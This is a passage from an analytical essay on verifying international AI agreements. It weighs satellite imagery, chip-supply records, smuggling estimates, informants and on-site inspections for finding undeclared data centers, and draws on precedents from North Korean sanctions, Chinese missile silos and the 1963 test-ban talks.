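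The boundary will also move if measured in computing capacity, because newer chips do more computation per megawatt. A 10 MW site would hold about 12,400 H100-equivalents with the mixture of chips at Abilene, and about 22,900 at the capacity per megawatt that Epoch projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028. A state could therefore put almost twice as much computing capacity into a building that looks the same.

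How much this matters depends on what an agreement limits. *How to Catch a GPU* compares the thresholds in several proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require monitoring of as few as 16 H100s. *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) would require a licence above 10^17 calculations a second and ban anything above 10^19. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets both limits ten times higher.

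At the H100's speed of 1.98 quadrillion calculations a second, Miotti's limits correspond to about 50 and 5,000 H100-equivalents, and Aguirre's to about 500 and 50,000. These figures would double if the proposals meant a more precise kind of arithmetic, which the chip performs at half the speed. Only Aguirre's ban is clearly above the size at which satellite images have worked. The monitoring and licensing thresholds are all at sizes where a data center looks like an office or a supermarket.

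### What the verification papers claim

Wasil and colleagues give the most hopeful account of satellites. They write that remote sensing can detect potential undeclared data centers, and that infrared imaging is particularly promising because the heat of computing hardware is difficult to mask. They also expect machine learning to improve the search. They are more cautious about energy use, where they say coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

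Their own list of ways to evade each method weakens the claim about heat. It includes building underground, releasing heat into a large body of water, and placing a data center inside a power plant, where its energy use would attract little attention. They say each method covers gaps in the others. That is a fair reason to use several methods, but it does not show how many hidden sites they would find together. They give no measured detection rate for data centers for any of the ten methods.

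*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, advises states to track AI chips and the factories that make them rather than rely on finding secret data centers. It argues that covert sites may be hard to detect, that chips are closer to the activity an agreement would regulate, and that only a few companies make them. It adds that advances in distributed training, in which computers in different places work on one model, would let several smaller sites act as one.

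In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat verifying that there are no hidden data centers and verifying that declared ones are used honestly as separate tasks for states. They propose six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside the chips, two use devices attached to the chips from outside, and three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. They include satellite images and other open sources only as less robust supplements.

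Inspectors can attach a device only to a chip they have found, so they must rely mainly on the three layers that depend on people to find hidden sites. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear. Their working paper considers the use of thousands of chips for several months and draws on 18 expert interviews and earlier research. It had not been formally peer reviewed when they released it.

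These papers disagree more about how much of the search should rely on satellites than about what satellites can photograph. Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024, before Clymer's test and before Epoch had published its methods for measuring cooling. Epoch's later work supports their claim that images can reveal a large computing site, at least if its location is already known. But it does not support the broader claim that infrared images would find concealed sites, because the published thermal studies began with known ones.

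### Deliberate concealment

A state that expected a search would probably try to hide the signs that searchers look for. It could build underground or share a building with another industry, generate its own electricity, and divide its chips among many small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out once such efforts are possible. They say this part of their analysis is very uncertain and needs more research.

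Each of these choices removes some evidence but may create other evidence. An underground site needs excavation, which satellites may see while it lasts, and it still has to release its heat somewhere. At Yongbyon, where the reactor dome could look cool, analysts looked at the warm water flowing out. A site with its own generators does not appear as a large new customer in a utility's records, but it needs turbines or engines and a supply of fuel. Seismic sensors can detect underground machinery, but only from nearby, so they are more useful for checking a suspected site than for finding one.

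Spreading the chips across many small sites is probably the hardest form of concealment for image analysts to counter, because the buildings would have no distinctive cooling. A stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents split into groups of 1,000 would need 100 sites. Each site would employ few people and leave few records, but together they would need more leases, deliveries and technicians than one large building.

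Having more sites can therefore make it easier for searchers to find at least one. For example, if they had only a 1 per cent chance of finding each of 100 sites, and the chances were independent, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. That discovery might lead to others through a shared supplier or employee. But if nobody could connect the site to a larger project, the state could call it an isolated mistake.

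Splitting its chips among small sites would also make it harder for the state to train a large model, because training usually requires chips to exchange a lot of data, which is easier within one building. Scher and Thiergart expect distributed training to reduce this disadvantage, so they warn that an agreement may have to monitor even relatively small data centers. A state that only wanted to run many copies of an existing model would need much less communication between sites.

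### Counting chips instead of buildings

Searching for chips through company records has one large advantage over searching for buildings, because few companies make advanced chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines used for the most advanced production. Under an agreement, inspectors at a few factories could therefore track every new chip to a declared site.

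That would not account for chips sold before the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch's catalogue of large sites covered facilities with about 3 million of them, or 15 per cent, and does not locate the other 17 million. Epoch's public project was looking for the largest and most visible data centers, so a government might be able to locate a larger share.

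Sales records cover much more. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the chips, or 78 per cent, to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the companies. The remaining 3.4 million or so belong to smaller known owners and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

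That limit would hold only if the known owners reported honestly where their chips were. A cooperative company might buy chips openly, then move them from a declared building to an undeclared one for a government to use. Sales records would still list the right owner. To rule this out, someone would have to visit the declared sites and count the chips.

A case in Malaysia shows what such a count can reveal. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) draws on Bloomberg reporting that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025. Nvidia's own inventory of the company's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The difference of about 50,000 processors equals roughly 111,000 H100-equivalents, enough to fill a large data center.

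A gap in an inventory does not show where the missing chips went. Megaspeed might have had equipment at places that Nvidia had not counted, and nobody has proved in court that the chips reached China. Epoch's model includes the possibility that none did. But the count gave investigators a specific number to ask about without first having to find a building.

### The smuggling estimate

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, so China's stock is a good test of how well outsiders can account for chips that somebody wants to hide. Epoch estimates with 90 per cent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and about a third of China's. The upper end would be more than half of China's capacity.

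Epoch reached these figures by two routes. The first starts with known cases in which chips allegedly left legal supply chains:

1. Add up the cases in indictments and news reports, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents.
2. Reduce the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China.
3. Increase it to allow for cases that nobody has discovered.

The last step has the largest effect on the estimate. Epoch assumes that investigators have detected between 10 and 80 per cent of the diverted chips, with a median of 25. If every known case were true, the total would be about 350,000 chips at 80 per cent detection and 2.8 million at 10 per cent. The median is partly based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody knows the rate for chip smuggling.

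Even the known cases are uncertain. Two of them, Megaspeed and the American server company Supermicro, account for nearly nine-tenths of the total. US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment through another company, but they explicitly state in the indictment only that $510 million worth reached China. Epoch's median estimate for this route, after its adjustments, is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

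The second route starts inside China, where selling the restricted chips is not illegal and dealers advertise them. Epoch multiplies the estimated number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers and sales of about 200 to 12,000 chips per dealer. After adding an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer, it gets a median estimate of about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

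The two results are reassuringly close, but they are not fully independent, because some of the same cases and probably some of the same chips appear in both. Epoch averages the two sets of simulated results, which it acknowledges raises the median and narrows the range. The separate ranges were 180,000 to 1.6 million and 230,000 to 2.3 million. If both methods share a mistake, the combined lower limit of 290,000 is too high.

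Earlier estimates offer limited confirmation of Epoch's. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. In 2025 an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter, used that figure to project 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Epoch based much of its dealer model on the same 2024 study. A mistake in how that study counted dealers or their sales would affect all three estimates.

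Even a correct total would not show that China has an undeclared data center, because no agreement yet requires China to declare its chips, and a Chinese company could be running smuggled ones in an ordinary building under its own name. Epoch's low and high figures differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 130 sites with 10,000 each. If China did declare its chips, outsiders could not use today's estimates to tell whether it had left some out.

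### Power records, informants and inspections

Searchers could use chip accounts to find out that chips are missing, and other evidence to work out where to look. Customs records might show a surge of AI hardware into a region with too few declared data centers to use it. The US State Department already checks some arms exports before it grants a licence, before shipment and after delivery, and Wasil and colleagues suggest similar checks for chips. A state could weaken this evidence by making its own chips or using older ones.

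Electricity records would reduce the number of buildings to examine. An analyst with a utility's data could list the customers whose demand stays high and flat all day, then compare the list with satellite images. A building with small cooling towers but the demand of a factory would stand out, as would a supposed warehouse drawing 10 MW. But a government hiding a data center may control the utility. The records would then have to come from intelligence services, and other states might be unable to check them.

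People inside a project can reveal things that outside instruments can't measure, such as what the computers are for. A construction worker might know that a building has far more cooling than its official use requires. Wasil and colleagues propose offering informants money, legal protection and secure channels. As an American precedent, they cite three people who reported Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds. Their reports led to a $415 million settlement in 2016, and the US securities regulator awarded the three $83 million.

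An employee of a secret state project would take a greater risk by speaking up than a banker in New York would. The state could keep the group small, restrict its communications and punish anyone who talked. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews with AI workers, so that workers would not have to come forward on their own. Staff at declared companies would be easier to interview than people whose work the state had concealed, although it might raise questions if specialists suddenly disappeared from their usual jobs.

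Inspectors have the best chance of settling a doubtful case because they could enter the building, count any AI chips and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. Scher and Thiergart say that such inspections could begin immediately because they require no new technology, though they would need the host's permission. In the example of ten hidden sites, inspectors could visit all 100 ambiguous buildings if an agreement let them choose sites that the state had not declared.

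A single inspection may not be enough, because an inspector can confirm that chips are in a room that day, but somebody may move them a week later. A broker who called himself William placed a $120 million order, which was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia's staff, yet Epoch counts the order's 2,400 chips among those that smugglers allegedly diverted. Future chips could report their approximate location by measuring how quickly they exchange signals with servers around the world, though Scher and Thiergart warn that an attacker who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the location.

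### What a covert project could hold

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, has tried to estimate how many chips would remain hidden if two states used all these methods. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to put their chips in data centers that both can audit. A supplement considers a Chinese government that starts diverting chips a year before the agreement. It estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that a competent effort could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity if the United States also carried out its policies competently.

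The scenario assumes a world total of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range corresponds to 200,000 to 2.8 million. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000, or 0.25 per cent of the total. Even 200,000 is twice the size of the largest site in Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, so a covert project could be large with only a tiny share of the world's chips.

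Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a writer who contributed some of the text, says the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 per cent hidden. The 1.5 per cent figure is slightly above the top of the supplement's range, so readers who treat it as the central estimate will overestimate how many hidden chips the project expects. According to the post, most chips are in data centers too big to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would reveal the rest.

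The estimate of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent looks optimistic beside current estimates. Epoch's median for smuggled chips alone is about 3 per cent of world capacity, and Koopmanschap and Barten's million unaccounted chips are about 5 per cent of the 20.2 million. The comparison is not quite fair because the world's stock is growing quickly. If it reached 200 million H100-equivalents, Epoch's median of 660,000 would be a third of 1 per cent, which is within the supplement's range. Governments could also demand sales records that public researchers cannot see.

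The supplement's range therefore depends on new chips going where the records indicate from now on, and on the United States enforcing its rules competently. It also covers only what China could take "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". The United States might well have ambiguous evidence of a larger project, such as a gap in an inventory or a building with too much cooling. The AI Futures Project says its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

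Hidden chips may become more dangerous over time even if their number stays the same. Astral Codex Ten reports that the project calculated a covert effort with 1.5 per cent of the world's computing capacity would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better algorithms would shorten that time if they leaked to the covert effort. They would also reduce the computing needed to train a dangerous model, so an agreement would have to lower its thresholds towards the sizes at which a data center looks like any other building.

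## Whether the ship-tracking case carries over to data centers

The North Korean cases suggest a simple argument for using open sources, such as commercial images and public records, to police an agreement on AI:

1. Investigators using open sources documented oil and coal shipments that a determined state was trying to hide.
2. A large data center is bigger than a ship, cannot move, and takes far longer to build than a tanker takes to unload.
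3. Investigators using open sources could therefore find large data centers that a state has not declared.

The conclusion follows only if investigators caught the ships because of size, permanence and time. But they also had ship identities to check, a few ports to watch, and rules that made much of what they saw there suspicious.

The claim about North Korea is only partly true. Governments often supplied the first sighting, as one did with the Yuk Tung, and nobody knows how many shipments went unseen. The record is good evidence that outsiders can prove a violation after someone points it out, but weaker evidence that they would have found it on their own.

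### Months instead of hours

The strongest point in favor of the analogy is that satellites have much more time to photograph a data center being built than a meeting between ships. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If builders work outdoors for only nine of those months, a satellite that gets one clear image a week photographs the site about 39 times. Two tankers that meet for six hours may not appear in any image. An analyst who is unsure about a building can also order a sharper image or wait to see what equipment arrives, but a tanker has usually left before the analyst can take a second look.

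If an analyst mistakes a data center for a warehouse, repeated images help little, because the next 38 will probably look like a warehouse too. Some projects also give analysts much less time. For example, xAI had its first Colossus site running in an old factory about four months after work began.

Late discovery is also a bigger problem for data centers than for ships. A report on a tanker is still useful a year after the delivery, because governments can act against the ship on its next voyage. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what AI agreements could learn from arms control, that detecting a forbidden training run after the developers have trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

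### What made the ships easier to find

A ship has to broadcast its identity, so silence, a false position or a duplicate IMO number is a clue. Buildings don't broadcast anything similar, and the nearest substitutes are permits, utility records and company announcements, which are most plentiful where owners aren't trying to hide. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia. Globaïa's *The Build-out*, a website that uses Epoch's data, lists 86 sites, of which only three are in China. It attributes the low number in China to the limits of open sources, not to where companies are building.

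The area to search is also much larger. A square 10 kilometres on each side covers Nampo's oil terminal and its approaches, and China is 96,000 times that size. A tanker has to come to the terminal, but a data center can be built almost anywhere with enough power. The Federation of American Scientists considers optical images useful for following construction but "not well suited" to finding data centers from scratch. Recent images are harder for the public to obtain than old ones, and a finished site changes little.

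Investigators could often suspect a foreign tanker just for being at Nampo, because they could check whether any government had reported the delivery. Data centers, by contrast, are lawful and common. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate by Pilz and Heim that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide draw more than 0.1 MW. Without a list of declared sites, even a search that found every data center could not show which ones were violations.

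Much of what the sanctions forbid also happens outdoors. A photograph of hoses between two tankers, or of coal going into a hold, can show the violation itself. But a data center looks the same from above whether it is used to train a model, answer customers' questions or store bank records. Even when a site's owner and location are public, it can be unclear who uses it. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as the user of Google's Omaha site, but marks this as "speculative".

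### The missile silos of 2021

The discovery of three fields of missile silos in northern China in the summer of 2021 is a closer precedent for finding undeclared data centers than any ship-tracking case. China had not announced the silos, and the analysts had no signals to follow.

The search began with an earlier find by Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists. He had used a short Chinese state television video of a military exercise to locate a missile training area, according to *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda 2026), an account by one of his colleagues. The training area, near Jilantai in Inner Mongolia, had silos under construction. Builders covered some of them with inflatable domes like those over tennis courts, which kept out the desert weather and hid the work from satellites.

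Decker Eveleth, a researcher linked to the Middlebury Institute, then found the same kind of dome near Yumen, in Gansu province. Lewis and Eveleth, in *Chinese ICBM Silos*, report 120 silos under construction there, about 3 kilometres apart. Eveleth spotted them after weeks of examining commercial images, according to Anchorage Daily News' *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021). He used images from Planet Labs, which photographed the area almost daily with 3-metre pixels. Lewis and Eveleth thought that sharper images alone could not have revealed the field, because each covers only about 30 square miles. They put the field's area at about 700 square miles, so an analyst would have needed at least 23 of those images to see all of it, and would have had no reason yet to order any.

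A data center would be almost as easy to see as the domes were. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* gives the area of the most common type of dome as 4,125 square metres, which is about 460 pixels at 3-metre resolution. A 10 MW data center of 2,000 square metres would fill about 220 pixels. A single dome could have been a sports hall, but analysts identified the field from its 120 similar structures on a regular grid in a desert, matching a known military site. Trenches also linked groups of ten silos to what may be launch control centers. A hidden data center might be a single building among other industrial buildings, with no such pattern around it.

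Work at Yumen began in March 2020, about fifteen months before the discovery. Lewis and Eveleth first said it had begun after February 2021, then found earlier work they had overlooked in old images. The first eleven shelters were solid sheds, which a search for domes would have missed. Once analysts knew the pattern, Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists found a second field near Hami less than five months after construction started there. The Federation's *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* projected about 110 silos from the outline of the grid. In August a US Air Force research institute publicized a third field, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*.

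The search for Chinese silos is encouraging for anyone looking for data centers, because analysts have many known data centers to learn from. But such a search depends heavily on the builder continuing to use a familiar design. The Federation warned against confirmation bias, particularly if there were relevant sites that nobody had yet spotted. China had also covered silos with camouflage nets and large rectangular structures during the 1970s and 1980s, so a fourth field without domes could have escaped the same search.

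The silo sites could also be mistaken for wind farms. According to Arise News' *China Building Second Nuclear Missiles Base, Analysts Say*, the Chinese state-owned newspaper Global Times reported suggestions that the sites were foundations for wind turbines. The Federation found turbines with similar spacing elsewhere, but sharper images distinguished them from domes. By the autumn, builders had removed more than 40 shelters, and new images showed what appeared to be silo hatches and roads with turns wide enough for missile trucks. Korda writes that US Strategic Command quickly confirmed the discoveries. This is further evidence, because the command has access to intelligence that the analysts lacked.

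None of this showed how many missiles China would put in the silos. When it announced the Hami field, the Federation estimated that Chinese intercontinental missiles could carry about 185 warheads. Filling the Yumen and Hami silos could raise that to 415 with one warhead per missile, or to more than 875 with three. Lewis leaned strongly towards the idea that China was building more silos than missiles, so that an attacker would not know which to hit. In the late 1970s the United States had planned 4,600 shelters for 200 missiles for the same reason. Eveleth, who had studied the same pictures as Lewis, was neutral on whether China was doing this. Similarly, analysts can count a data center's chillers without knowing which chips they cool.

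The silos were easier to identify than an undeclared data center would be, for two reasons. First, a silo has hardly any civilian use. Daley cites work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast fixed missiles with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. He places AI computing between the two, since a large cluster of chips is a visible industrial site but may serve both permitted and forbidden work. Second, China had less reason to hide the silos than a state breaking an agreement would have, because no treaty limited their number and a rival's knowledge of them may help deter an attack. The discovery is good evidence that outsiders can find large, unannounced construction, but not that they can find a site whose builder is mainly trying to avoid detection.

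### How much doubt governments accept

No search would find every undeclared data center, so governments would have to decide how much risk of missing one they could accept. They faced a similar decision over nuclear tests in early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. It asked for seven visits a year on Soviet territory, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

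American records largely support him. ICAAD's *Current Status Geneva Test Ban Negotiations*, an Eisenhower-era background paper, shows that officials had rejected any quota that rested on "a purely political decision" and insisted on scientific facts. By February 1963 the official position was ten inspections, but William Foster, who led the US arms control agency, told CIA director John McCone that he thought six would do. McCone's account is in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the File*. Better seismology had influenced Foster's estimates, but it could not show that six inspections were enough and five were too few.

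Foster expected 40 or 50 unexplained tremors a year and thought that intelligence might rule out as many as half. Suppose that 25 suspicious tremors remained, that some were secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random and always recognized a test. Their chances would have been:

| Visits a year | Chance of catching a single test | Chance of catching at least one of six tests |
|---|---|---|
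| 3 | 12% | 58% |
| 7 | 28% | 90% |
| 10 | 40% | 97% |

Six is a realistic number because, according to the memorandum, turning a new type of fusion device into a weapon would take six or eight tests. Foster's staff believed that the Soviets could probably get away with one or a few small tests, but not with a meaningful series. The difference between three and seven visits therefore mattered for security. But a president would still have to judge whether a one-in-ten chance of missing a whole series was acceptable.

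The chance of catching a test also depends on the intelligence. Foster relied largely on intercepted Soviet communications, and McCone pointed out that the Soviets could prevent interception by using land lines. If all 50 tremors had remained suspicious, seven visits would have had only a 62 per cent chance of catching at least one of six tests.

The governments never agreed on the number of inspections. The Soviets believed that Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had offered two to four in informal conversations without an interpreter, while Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. The American and British negotiators replied that they would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water without inspections, according to the U.S.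 State Department's *Editorial Note*. The treaty that followed left underground tests legal. Governments negotiating over AI might similarly regulate only data centers large enough to find from outside.

Opponents of a test ban also cited uncertain methods of evasion. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, and opponents stressed the assumptions that made this look easiest. Underwater data centers could be used similarly in a debate over AI limits. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes them as a proposed way to evade limits, but says it was unclear whether anyone could build them at the scale needed to train leading models. It also found that nobody had seriously investigated whether others could detect them. Daley expects some objections of this kind to expose real defects and others to be "killer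 amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". He recommends testing such objections jointly before governments commit to positions.

### What an agreement would have to supply

Satellite images were useful against smugglers because the UN resolutions defined what was illegal, required suppliers to report lawful oil deliveries, and directed states to inspect suspect ships in their ports. An AI agreement would need equivalents: a size above which states must declare a data center, a list of declared sites, and a right to visit sites not on the list.

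If states had to list their data centers, a satellite image of an unlisted one could be evidence of a violation. States have accepted similar disclosures before. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. States should probably have to declare a data center when builders clear the ground, so that an undeclared building site would already be a breach and inspectors could act before the computers were running.

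The list should also include large data centers that do not run AI, and probably bitcoin mines, because analysts would otherwise keep flagging them. Some nuclear agreements already require states to declare certain non-nuclear facilities, such as those next to nuclear ones.

Checking the list of declared data centers would not be enough. Baker reports that the international system for inspecting nuclear sites originally focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although in those cases the state gave up its weapons program, or others discovered it, before it produced a weapon. After Iraq came close to producing one, governments strengthened the system. Inspectors now also receive tips from national intelligence agencies, much as the UN Panel of Experts did from governments. Baker knows of no major failure by the strongest version of this system, but its record would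 not include a facility that nobody has found.

Satellite images can be used to check a size threshold only if it is based on something visible from outside. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, four name no threshold, and the others use an amount of computation, a computing speed or a number of chips. A limit on a site's power capacity would be much easier to check, and 10 MW is the lowest level at which published tests support detection. The parties would have to review the limit as chips improved. Below it, they would have to rely on chip records and informants or accept the risk, as governments did with underground nuclear tests.

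The right to visit flagged sites matters most, and its value would depend on the number of visits. If analysts were left with 110 suspicious buildings, ten of them undeclared data centers, and could not narrow the list further, ten visits to buildings chosen at random would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one, and thirty visits about 96 per cent. If only one of 101 buildings were an undeclared data center, the chances would be 10 and 30 per cent. A single very large site would usually be easier to pick out from images, so inspectors would not have to choose at random.

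States would worry, as Khrushchev did, that inspectors were spying. Daley proposes letting the inspected side verify what the monitors collect and keep. But he warns that limiting access leaves more doubt, which opponents can use to demand stricter checks and more access. A fixed number of visits would at least limit what each side had to reveal.

The agreement would also have to specify what happens if a state refuses a visit. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could treat refusal as a breach in itself and presume that it indicates a violation. The agreement would need a short deadline for the visit, because workers could truck chips out of a building while diplomats argued. Frequent satellite images between the request and the visit might show the trucks.

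Satellite images showed the Sophia loading coal in 2024, but South Korea could act only because the ship later entered one of its ports. A data center doesn't move, so inspectors need the right to visit it. The state accused of hiding it must not be able to veto that visit the way members of the 1718 Committee can block a proposal to sanction a ship.
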